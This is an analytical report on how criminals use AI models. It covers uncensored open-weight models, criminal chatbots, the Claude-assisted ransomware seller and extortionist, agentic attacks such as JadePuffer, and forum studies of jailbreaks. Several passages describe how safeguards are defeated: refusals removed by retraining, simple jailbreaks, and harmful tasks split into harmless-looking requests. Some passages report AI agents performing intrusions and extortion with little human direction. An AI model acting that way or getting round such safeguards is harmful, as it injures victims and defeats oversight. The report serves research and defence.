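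People also have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. A security tester hired by a company to attack its systems needs to ask many of the same questions as a criminal. Doctors and medical students ask about overdoses and poisons. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 390 uncensored models for medicine and anatomy, and suggests that people made models for such fields because ordinary ones refuse too many questions.

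Some makers object instead to government censorship. The search company Perplexity made R1-1776, the second most liked model in the class, by retraining a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

The same product could serve both penetration testers and thieves, so it can be hard to tell which it is meant for. The company WhiteRabbitNeo publishes models for offensive cybersecurity and sells access to them as an assistant for security professionals. The researchers count its website among the malicious services, partly because the example requests on its home page are for attack code. They also found underground forum posts that mentioned it.

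### Why the developer cannot take a model back

The study describes an erotic role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, whose model passed through several parties between developer and customer. Mistral released the original model, a modifier trained it to answer without refusals and put the result on Hugging Face, and another account uploaded a compressed copy. The service renamed that copy so that customers would not recognise it as a free model. None of these parties needed to contact the others.

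Some modifiers, such as WhiteRabbitNeo, are companies that run their own services. Many others appear to be hobbyists who give their models away and get no share of what a deployer later earns. The work is cheap and partly automated, and Hugging Face offers a tool for retraining models. A modifier who changes a model heavily enough can take on duties under EU law, but may not know who uses the result. Sometimes the deployer modifies the model, as apparently happened with the leaked "hacker AI" built on a Mistral model.

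Only the host can easily remove a file. Hugging Face had marked 1,916 of the uncensored models, about one in six, as unsuitable for some audiences. This label warns visitors but leaves the files available. According to the researchers, Hugging Face acts on models that break its rules only after a user reports them.

Removing a model from Hugging Face can leave copies on other sites. Of the models, 3,826, or 33 percent, were also on at least one of five other hosts. Two of those hosts, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services after hearing about the results. Even if every host removed a model, people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

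Model owners can also object on the basis of their licences. Of the 98 uncensored models behind the web applications, 25 had licences that forbid commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications breached at least one of these licences. Owners therefore have grounds to complain about companies that trade openly. Such complaints are unlikely to worry anonymous malware sellers, and breaches are harder to find when deployers rename their models.

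### What free substitutes do to prices

The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users taught beginners how to run a model at home instead of paying for a service, and recommended 60 different models in total. Twelve sets of instructions are not many, but everyone on a forum can use the same set if it works.

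Sellers in these markets charge for models that anyone can download for free. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. A buyer who can follow instructions will therefore weigh the price of a subscription against an evening spent setting up the model. Sellers can still charge for convenience or computing, but not much for the model itself.

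Prices on the open web fit this reasoning. The 52 applications charged for 87 percent of the closed models they offered, but for only 59 percent of the uncensored open-weight ones. The erotic role-play service charged $19.99 a month for its cheapest membership and up to $99.99 for tiers that added stronger models, including GPT-4.

Underground prices have fallen, from €109 a month for the original WormGPT to $35 for Luciferus and $8 for MessiahGPT. Free open-weight models are probably one reason, but jailbreaks and free wrappers such as KawaiiGPT also compete with paid services. Nobody has measured how much each has contributed. Xanthorox still charged $300 a month for access to commercial models, so low prices for open-weight services have not lowered prices across the whole market.

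Free substitutes probably also change who buys. Buyers with enough skill to install a model leave first, so those who remain are the least able to tell a good service from a bad one. This worsens the lemons problem and gives sellers even less reason to improve their products.

### Strong models that hardly refuse

Most of the popular models in the 2025 study are small and old. The open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable, and some will help with an attack with little or no modification. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped British and American government testers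 develop exploits without objecting.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with others' findings on GLM-5.2. A criminal doesn't need someone to modify a model if the developer's own version answers malicious requests.

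A strong model can produce working software exploits as well as phishing emails. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. If a victim simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

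Each attack required about $1,000 of computing, which would pay for over two years of the cheapest Luciferus subscription. This kind of work therefore costs money even though the model files are free. The largest models are also too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most users have to rent servers or buy access from a company that runs the model, and such a company can watch for abuse.

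This obstacle may not last long for any given level of ability. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

### What Moonshot removed before release

A developer that publishes a model's files has to do most of its safety work before release. Trained refusals are weak protection for such a model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested models before and after modifiers removed their refusals by retraining or other means, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 13–21 percent to 68–78 percent.

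Moonshot tried to limit what its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, learned about security. It announced the model in October 2026 and published the files in November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the training text and security exercises in the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

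To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

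K3.1 Pro is therefore much better at hacking than the model it replaced. It would have scored 57 points higher than K3 without the cuts, which removed about a sixth of that gain. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. An attacker who can read unfamiliar code and work through a long task has many of the abilities needed to exploit a flaw.

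According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It also argued that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than V4.1-Flash with the cuts, but without them it would have given criminals a better free hacking model.

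These scores describe the model as Moonshot released it, before any modification. Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing refusals, because the modifier has to find suitable training material and pay to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. But K3.1 Pro is only 9.5 points below the version without the cuts, and users can supply some of the missing information in their requests. A useful test would be to retrain the released model on security material and measure how much computing it takes to get back to 90.5 percent.

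An outside test suggests that the model was still very capable after the cuts. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compared the two models on simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three of the networks, and neither model completed the hardest one. AISI described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

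### How far open-weight models lag

Even without cuts, open-weight models have so far been behind the best closed ones. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based this on GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The estimate came out a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

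AISI had measured a slightly smaller gap in July, when its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro's files appeared about five months after Mythos 5, within the July range.

The danger from open-weight models can grow even if the gap stays steady, because both kinds of model keep improving. In one test, the British and American governments had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. If open-weight models stay six months behind, anyone who can pay for the computing should be able to run one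 that matches those American models by early 2027.

Defenders can use the months before an open-weight model matches a restricted one to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, in August. The defenders therefore had a head start of about four months, and when it ended many of them still had to fix the vulnerabilities they had found.

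## Ransomware written with a model and sold to other criminals

Criminals can also use a model to write malicious software and sell the software instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described someone based in the United Kingdom who had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it for sale on criminal forums. This seller was neither a modifier nor a deployer, since they used Claude through an account, as any customer would, and did not alter it or pass other people's requests to it.

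### Three products from $400 to $1,200

The seller had been advertising on at least three forums since January 2025. The ransomware itself cost $400. A full kit for running a ransomware service, including a control panel for tracking victims, cost $800, and a crypter cost $1,200. The seller claimed that everything was for education and research only.

Anthropic concluded that the seller seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts of the ransomware without Claude. Anthropic could see how the seller used Claude, so it was best placed to judge this. But relying on a model doesn't prove that someone needs it. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

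There is less evidence about sales. Anthropic reproduces the seller's first advertisement, dated 17 January 2025, and in its shorter summary of the case it mentions sales to other cybercriminals at these prices. It has not published the number of buyers, the seller's income or any victims, so the seller may have had many customers or hardly any.

The seller's prices were ordinary. Sophos' *‘Junk gun’ ransomware* examined 19 crude ransomware products that appeared on four forums between June 2023 and February 2024. The median price was $375, and most sellers charged a one-time fee. One developer gave his product away after struggling to find buyers, while another said he had earned more than he expected. Cheap ransomware was therefore available well before Anthropic's case, and using Claude did not lead this seller to charge noticeably less. The seller was unusual in apparently lacking the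 skills to make the product.

Anthropic calls the business ransomware-as-a-service, but describes fixed prices and no share of the ransoms. LockBit's operator would have taken $200,000 from a single $1 million ransom, and this seller would have had to sell 250 of the $800 kits to earn as much. But the seller got paid even if the buyer's attack failed, as chatbot sellers do.

### After the account closed

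Anthropic banned the seller's account, alerted its partners and introduced new methods for detecting people who upload, change or generate malware on its platform. These measures did not affect copies that buyers already had. Buyers and any affiliates they recruited could use the ransomware without Claude, so Anthropic's safeguards could work only while the seller was still developing it.

At that stage, the seller prompted Claude many times, and Anthropic describes the ransomware becoming more sophisticated as the prompting continued. Each request was another chance for Claude to refuse or for Anthropic to notice. But more requests do not always make the purpose clearer, because criminals divide harmful jobs into requests that each look harmless, according to *LLMs & Ransomware*, a December 2025 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

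Finished code can also spread quickly. Malware from the Russian-speaking developer appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing it. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic thinks may mean the developer was already using it against victims. Banning the developer the next day would have been too late to stop that version.

A ban can still make the product less useful over time. Antivirus companies learn to recognise ransomware, so somebody has to keep changing it, and a seller who depends on a model may not be able to after losing access. The seller can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. However, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require considerable expertise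 and computing power. Those requirements would be a serious obstacle for someone who can't program.

Antivirus software can still stop ransomware after it has been sold. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research groups think its makers wrote partly with a language model. The company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. Unit 42 argues that AI has not yet helped malware authors get their programs onto defended computers, which is a different problem from creating them.

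These figures probably understate how much AI-written malware criminals were using. The data end in June 2025 and cover only customers of Unit 42's parent company, whose products did the blocking. The researchers also searched for exact copies of the 405 files, so they would have missed any copy disguised with a crypter.

### Selling software and selling access

The two businesses leave the model's developer with very different views of the crime.

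| | Access to a chatbot | Ransomware made with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the seller needs | Enough to set up a wrapper or run an open-weight model | Enough to get working software out of a model |
| Skill the buyer needs | Enough to turn the chatbot's answers into an attack | Enough to get into a victim's network and run finished software |
| Requests the developer can see | The buyers' requests, if the developer hosts the model | Only the seller's requests |
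| How the seller earns money | Subscriptions or charges per message | Usually one payment per copy, or a share of ransoms |
| Who attacks the victim | The buyer | The buyer or an affiliate |
| Effect of closing the seller's account | Buyers lose access until the seller finds another account | Development may stop, but existing copies still work |

The model's developer may recognise a ransomware seller more easily than a chatbot seller, because the ransomware seller keeps returning to the same project, while the chatbot seller's account mixes requests from many buyers. But if the developer misses the ransomware seller, it has no later requests from the buyers to examine.

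Some ransomware groups give their affiliates AI tools. In October 2025, ReliaQuest reported that 80 percent of the ransomware services it observed offered "automation or other AI tools", according to Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025). This figure seems to include ordinary automation, so the share offering a language model may be much lower. SentinelLABS describes one service, Global Group, that advertised an AI chat feature in mid-2025. The feature supposedly analyses information about a victim, such as its revenue, and adapts the messages demanding payment. If a group builds such a feature on a hosted model, the model's developer can also see part of the attack during the negotiation.

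### AI specialists for hire

Criminals who can't get what they want from a model can look for someone to get it for them. Since the start of 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or partner with people who run AI for others. Forum users who already recruited programmers and people skilled at deceiving victims began advertising for prompt engineers, who write instructions for models.

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes similar requests. One user wanted help building an AI call centre, which criminals could use to deceive people by phone, and received many offers. Others were looking for face-swapping software or someone who knew how to connect models to other programs. A seller who claimed two years of experience with AI asked between $1,500 and more than $8,000 for a complete custom product, compared with $400 for the ransomware.

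Demand for prompt engineers may not last if models become easier to direct, just as it didn't last for the help criminals once sold with hard-to-use hacking tools. People who can build a call centre may stay in demand for longer, because that work involves more than writing instructions.

Most criminals probably don't need to pay a specialist $1,500. Rapid7 finds that they mainly use AI for routine work, such as writing phishing messages, fixing code, translating messages to victims and sorting stolen data. ReliaQuest likewise finds that they use AI to save time or effort in the frauds and break-ins they already carry out.

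Sophos, Rapid7 and ReliaQuest all sell protection against cybercrime, so they have an interest in making the threat seem serious. Their evidence about specialists is also mostly advertisements and forum posts, which show that people want to hire or be hired but not how many find work. Their finding that most AI use is routine is easier to believe, because they would have more to gain from reporting powerful new criminal tools.

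### Fewer people in each attack

A model can also let one criminal do several people's jobs without hiring specialists. Anthropic's 2025 report describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find weak points in networks, break in, sort the stolen data, decide how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The attacker may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

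The attacker threatened to publish the data, not to keep it locked, and so did not need a ransomware seller either. The attacker used Claude throughout, so Anthropic could in principle see far more of this crime than of an attack by a buyer of the $400 ransomware. Anthropic still banned the accounts only after the attacker had reached many victims.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a French-speaking operator it suspected was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. This person collected passwords and keys that programmers had left in mobile apps, used them to break into companies, and ran a shop selling stolen card details. In cybercrime-as-a-service, three specialists might split these jobs. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 organisations it served, with AI agents doing nearly all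 of the work.

In the JadePuffer case, which Sysdig investigated in 2026, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, from writing the attack code to negotiating with the victim, according to Axios. At one point an agent rewrote the code in 31 seconds and carried on. But Walton noted that the model may have made up the Bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack did not encrypt the data in a way that would let the victim recover it.

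If the address was invented, the hacker could not have received any money. Hughes and colleagues argue that dull logistical work holds back criminal businesses, and collecting payment is one of the duller parts of ransomware. A victim who learns that the data is gone for good also has less reason to pay. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could run a similar operation. However, such a person might be less likely to notice these mistakes.

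People still do some of the work in other attacks. In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender investigated its first attack carried out partly by a human operator and partly by an AI agent, according to Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*. The security company ZeroFox predicts in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) that agents will very likely reshape the work of ransomware affiliates within six to 12 months.

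These cases show that one person can now do more, but they don't show how common this is. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. SentinelLABS warns that most evidence about criminals' use of models comes from the models' developers, which makes it easy to read too much into a few cases. SentinelLABS also found that models had made ransomware groups faster without giving them fundamentally new methods.

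Lone attackers and small groups are not necessarily the result of AI either. Some forum users in Sophos' study of cheap ransomware claimed to have carried out whole attacks alone in 2023 or early 2024, and some preferred working alone because they could keep all the proceeds. SentinelLABS found that small, short-lived groups were replacing large ones such as LockBit, but it attributed the large groups' decline to police pressure and sanctions. It thinks AI is speeding up a change that had already begun.

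Forum users seem to expect models to replace some specialists. Sophos found people worrying that AI would leave less work for those who write malware and scripts. Rapid7 reports that AI lets more criminals do tasks that once required outside help. The British ransomware seller, for example, would apparently have had to hire a programmer without Claude.

The evidence that models remove people from an attack is stronger than the evidence that they add specialists to it, because investigators have examined attacks by lone operators, while the hiring posts mostly show what people were looking for. But the supply of AI access has created other jobs. Anthropic reports that groups who steal keys and logins often sell them through brokers, who supply resellers. A lone attacker who buys access this way may no longer need a programmer or a negotiator, but depends on a thief, a broker and a reseller.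 Some attackers do without these suppliers. One French-speaking political hacker wrote a program to find exposed keys, and used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month.

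## What forum users say and do with these tools

Developers and security companies publish striking cases, while discussions on criminal forums cover a wider range of people, including those who try a tool and get nowhere. In the largest academic study of these discussions, Hughes and colleagues found plenty of curiosity about criminal chatbots but little sign that novices got useful results from them. Several security companies instead counted posts about AI and reported a boom.

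### Which threads the researchers read

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding" (having a model write a program from plain-language instructions without worrying much about the code). The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Some search terms were everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads may have had little to do with AI.

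Two people read about 3,200 of the threads closely. They chose 300 at random, and another 300 at random from topics that a computer program had identified. To select the remaining 2,603, the researchers asked a language model to find discussions of vibe coding and its use in hacking.

About 80 percent of the threads the model selected were relevant. It also had to label them, for example by marking those in which a user had overcome a barrier with AI's help, but almost all of these labels were wrong. The model applied the "overcame a barrier" label to 106 threads, so that count is not reliable evidence of whether AI helps novices. The researchers did not use the labels.

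The model's selection was also unrepresentative. It chose mostly long discussions of coding, although other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples. The researchers warn that the selection would have been "wholly misleading" on its own.

### Curiosity about criminal chatbots

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime, usually in very general terms. They wrote very little about how useful the chatbots were. Many reviewers thought the chatbots were not useful, and some users complained that the code did not work unless an expert guided the chatbot. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of novices using one of these products successfully, either to learn or to build a working tool.

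Discussion of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, as users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. A decline in discussion doesn't prove that a product failed. Threads about using AI to write web articles also became less common, and the researchers think this may be because users had learned how and no longer needed to ask. But those users had first shared their methods and reported successes, which hardly anyone did for criminal chatbots. The researchers reasonably interpret the two declines differently, based on what people wrote rather than the number of threads.

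A smaller study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) also found that forum users were curious about AI but doubted how well it worked. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the study covered 163 threads posted on 21 forums between January and July 2025, 50 of which were about selling, requesting or reviewing criminal AI products. WormGPT received about a quarter of all product mentions, although the original had closed nearly two years earlier. Buyers argued about quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed.

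*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the conversation is about AI in nine hacking and fraud communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, which neither of the studies above did for criminals' conversation. Of 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, 1,102, or 0.3 percent, contained an AI term. WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names appeared 109 times in total. The hacking community produced 62 percent of the AI posts and comments, while the two communities concerned with exploiting banks and laundering money produced eight in total.

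Sundriyal and colleagues use a strong word when they write that AI "saturates" the communities where users share knowledge. Even in the hacking community, only about 1 percent of posts and comments mentioned AI, though that average includes almost five years before ChatGPT, when users rarely mentioned it. The researchers also left out the boards that criminal marketplaces run for their customers, so they probably missed many advertisements.

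### Who gets useful code

Forum users had more success using mainstream models for ordinary programming. One had tried ten scripts for downloading emails, but none did what he wanted until ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most such stories came from people's day jobs or hobbies. Users who wrote malware or crypters with a model's help mainly reported that it saved them time, and most could already program. One warned that without a basic knowledge of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke".

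More experienced users often mocked beginners' attempts. When someone posted instructions for using DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software, another user replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could finish work in an hour a day.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of code did not hold novices back. Ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums, and their makers often give them away once the scripts become less effective. A beginner who can't get a working program from a chatbot can download one instead. Many beginners also join forums for company and to belong to a hacker community, which a chatbot does not give them.

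AI made a clearer difference to people who were already producing text and images in bulk. They used it to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, to run social media bots and to write to the victims of romance scams. They shared detailed methods and discussed their results, so people who found a profitable use for AI were evidently willing to talk about it. This makes the lack of similar posts about malware more meaningful.

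Even these schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and returns fell as more people copied them. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

### Claude and fake resellers in 2026

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had begun using Claude widely from January, at about the same time as software companies. Most used it for the kind of code any business might need. Novices complained that they still could not get anything useful from it. Others announced projects they had finished with AI, then found they could not make money from them.

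The popularity of Claude also attracted fraud. More people offered access to Claude, or upgrades to its expensive "Max" subscription, that did not exist.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which a language model had selected in a search for discussions of vibe coding. Their sample would therefore have been full of people programming with AI even if most forum users were doing something else. A separate count of threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, so interest in it certainly grew, but it is much less clear how many users adopted it.

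Hughes and colleagues also changed their wording during the year. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, prepared for a workshop in June, they wrote that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for cybercrime-specific coding. In the revised abstract, they wrote only that criminals were not widely using it to overcome skill barriers. The new wording leaves more room for gains by skilled users, but the finding about novices is the same. Neither version shows what current models can do, because developers have released much stronger ones since July.

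### Safeguards that add cost and delay

From late 2024, forum users had increasing trouble finding jailbreaks for mainstream models, and those they found usually worked for a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and less capable. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* describes similar complaints. People who asked for a Claude jailbreak learned that the easy public ones were gone, and that new ones were expensive to develop because the accounts used for testing eventually got banned.

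Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can reduce crime even when people can get around them, because getting around them takes time and money. A jailbreak that lasts a day is enough for a single phishing email, but someone who wants to automate conversations with thousands of victims has to keep finding new jailbreaks, and the operation stops whenever one fails. If each victim brings in very little, these interruptions could make the scheme unprofitable.

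Forum posts show that users found safeguards frustrating, but not how many schemes they abandoned as a result. Novices also got little out of criminal chatbots that rarely refused requests, so lack of skill may have held them back more than refusals did. But many of those chatbots ran on weak models, which could also explain the poor results. Jailbreak-as-a-service reduces the burden of safeguards, because a seller can find one new jailbreak and spread the cost over many customers.

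Customers pay for that work through the price of the service, so Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of illicit services over time to measure how effective some safeguards are. Their example is a 2023 advertisement for fake nude images of women, which cost $1 for one picture or $75 for 90. Few people would pay that if mainstream image generators made such pictures for free. In early 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people with few restrictions, so the price of these services should have fallen. The researchers give no later prices to show whether it did.

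Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as growing demand for stolen accounts or free alternatives to criminal chatbots. Comparing the prices that similar resellers charge for jailbroken and ordinary access to the same model might be more informative. If ordinary access cost $20 a month and jailbroken access cost $50, buyers would be paying about $30 a month to avoid refusals. The comparison would work only if the sellers delivered what they advertised.

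### A boom in posts

An analyst at the security company Thrive counted 38 dark web forum posts about AI hacking tools in December 2025 and nearly 1,500 in February 2026. Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy* (2026) presents this as proof of "a market forming in real time". It does not explain which forums the analyst searched, which terms counted as a match, or whether the search was the same in both months.

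Flashpoint, which collects information from criminal forums and chat channels, found more than 6 million mentions of AI in the same December, over 150,000 times as many as Thrive's analyst counted. The two companies were evidently counting very different things. Flashpoint's figures come from several of its publications and from Enterprise Security Tech, which reported the count for early 2025.

| Period | Posts or mentions Flashpoint counted | Monthly average |
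|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Over 2.5 million | About 500,000 |
| November 2025 | 362,000 | 362,000 |
| December 2025 | Over 6 million | Over 6 million |
| January to June 2026 | Over 22 million | About 3.7 million |
| September 2026 | 8.8 million | 8.8 million |
| October 2026 | 17.4 million | 17.4 million |

The 1,500 percent increase that Flashpoint (2026) reported from November to December partly reflects an unusually quiet November, which had fewer mentions than the average for early 2025. Flashpoint took the increase as a sign that criminals were moving from experiments to working systems, but the first half of 2026, covered by its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), averaged well below the December figure. If criminals had changed how they worked in December, it would be odd for the number of posts to fall afterwards.

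Changes in Flashpoint's searches may explain some of these swings. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026), which gives the figures for September and October, says the company's search terms change over time. It also says the posts do not represent separate criminals, services or confirmed attacks.

Even so, people on these forums probably talked about AI much more in 2026. Hughes and colleagues' collection grew from 97,895 threads to 175,290 when they added seven months of data. That is about 11,000 new threads a month, up from about 2,600. They do not explain the increase, and some of it may come from changes in which forums the collection covers.

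### From a mention to a crime

A tool can be advertised in many posts and still sell very little. A seller who advertises one chatbot in 200 Telegram channels every day for 30 days produces 6,000 posts, even if only three people buy it and only one of them uses it to cheat someone. A count of these posts also misses the crime when someone writes a scam email with a free ChatGPT account.

Flashpoint counted 13.6 million posts on Telegram in October 2026 and warned that sellers often repeat their advertisements across channels.

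Advertisements are unreliable evidence that a product uses AI in any important way. Sophos found a seller promoting an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a long-established hacking tool, partly by advertising a new connection to Claude. A forum administrator claimed to have used Claude Code to improve a program for disguising malware, but his post was almost identical to one that someone else had published on X the day before.

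Benoît Dupont told Help Net Security that researchers could track what share of criminal products claim to use AI. That share would not rise just because people posted more overall. He added that "advertising does not mean adoption". If sellers keep labeling old tools as AI, the share could rise without any change in how criminals work.

Sales figures are much harder to find. Thrive cites a leaked WormGPT database listing 19,000 subscribers, but does not say how many had paid, and describes the latest version as free. If the share who paid was as low as at the service built on a disguised Mistral model, at most about 950 of them did.

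Crime complaints are much more direct evidence of harm than forum posts are. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 about fraud involving AI, with losses of over $893 million. They put losses from all cyber-enabled crime in the United States at $16.6 billion in 2024. But victims may not know whether a criminal used AI, and the complaint totals don't separate criminals who bought an underground chatbot from those who used an ordinary image or voice generator.

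People sometimes confuse these measures when they repeat them. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, correctly described Flashpoint's 1,500 percent figure as a rise in discussions. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's website, *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), misreported it as a surge in "AI-enabled cybercrime". Flashpoint's announcement had encouraged the mistake by placing a heading about a surge in "illicit activity" above a paragraph about discussions.

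### What the counters have to gain

Flashpoint sells access to the kind of information it counts. When it announced its midyear report, Flashpoint (2026) quoted its chief executive, Josh Lefkowitz, saying that such information was "the only way to keep pace" with criminals. Thrive also has a commercial reason to present AI as a growing threat. Both companies benefit when readers assume that more posts mean more attacks, though this doesn't make either count false. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend.

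The University of Strathclyde announced in *AI has yet to transform cybercrime* that the study had analysed 100 million posts, but that is the size of the whole CrimeBB collection. The researchers searched the collection for relevant threads, kept 97,895 threads, and closely read about 3 percent of those. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, Collier advised industry "don't panic yet" and said that poorly secured AI systems at companies were the more immediate danger.

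### Successful users who stay silent

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, and some criminals may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Successful users also have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity attracts competitors and police. One forum user wrote that the successful minority "would never want to attract any attention to themselves".

In January 2026, Check Point Research found that a single developer had used an AI programming tool to build VoidLink, a sophisticated program for controlling hacked Linux computers, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. VoidLink looked like the work of a team, and Check Point learned otherwise only because the developer accidentally exposed the planning files. The company says capable users like this one leave far fewer traces on open forums, where most people ask a model for malware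 as if they were using a search engine.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming hacking, forum users would already be selling tools, guides or services based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This is a good argument about techniques that spread widely, but it is less convincing for someone like VoidLink's developer, who had no need to sell the method.

Another explanation for the lack of forum discussion, according to Flashpoint, is that criminals increasingly run models on their own computers and no longer need to ask for help or buy access. If so, posts about AI should have become less common, but Flashpoint's own counts of these posts rose sharply later in the year. Check Point also found in early 2026 that criminals wanted to run their own models but were disappointed with the results. One seller of hacking tools called doing so "more of a burden than something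 productive". Open-weight models have improved considerably since then, so more criminals may now find running their own worthwhile.

### Whether novices benefit

Check Point disagrees with Hughes and colleagues about novices. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) says the company's annual report describes intrusions in which AI ran thousands of commands with little human direction. THE Journal argues that this lowers the barrier of expertise between advanced attackers and less skilled criminals. GNET goes further and says that criminals with modest resources benefit most from AI. It describes an attack in which relatively unskilled hackers used leading models to find weaknesses and build tools.

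Some of this disagreement is about who counts as a novice. The hackers GNET describes knew some cybersecurity, whereas many of the novices in Hughes and colleagues' study could not tell why their code had failed. VoidLink's developer was an expert. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* describes another operation, Bissa Scanner, that used Claude Code in a supporting role and broke into more than 900 systems. The scale of that operation does not show that a beginner could have run it.

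The British ransomware seller, who apparently could not write the difficult parts without Claude, is a better counterexample. Someone reading the forums might have seen only another advertisement for cheap ransomware. A study of forum posts can easily miss a novice who succeeds this way. Novices who fail are easier to see because they often ask for help in public.

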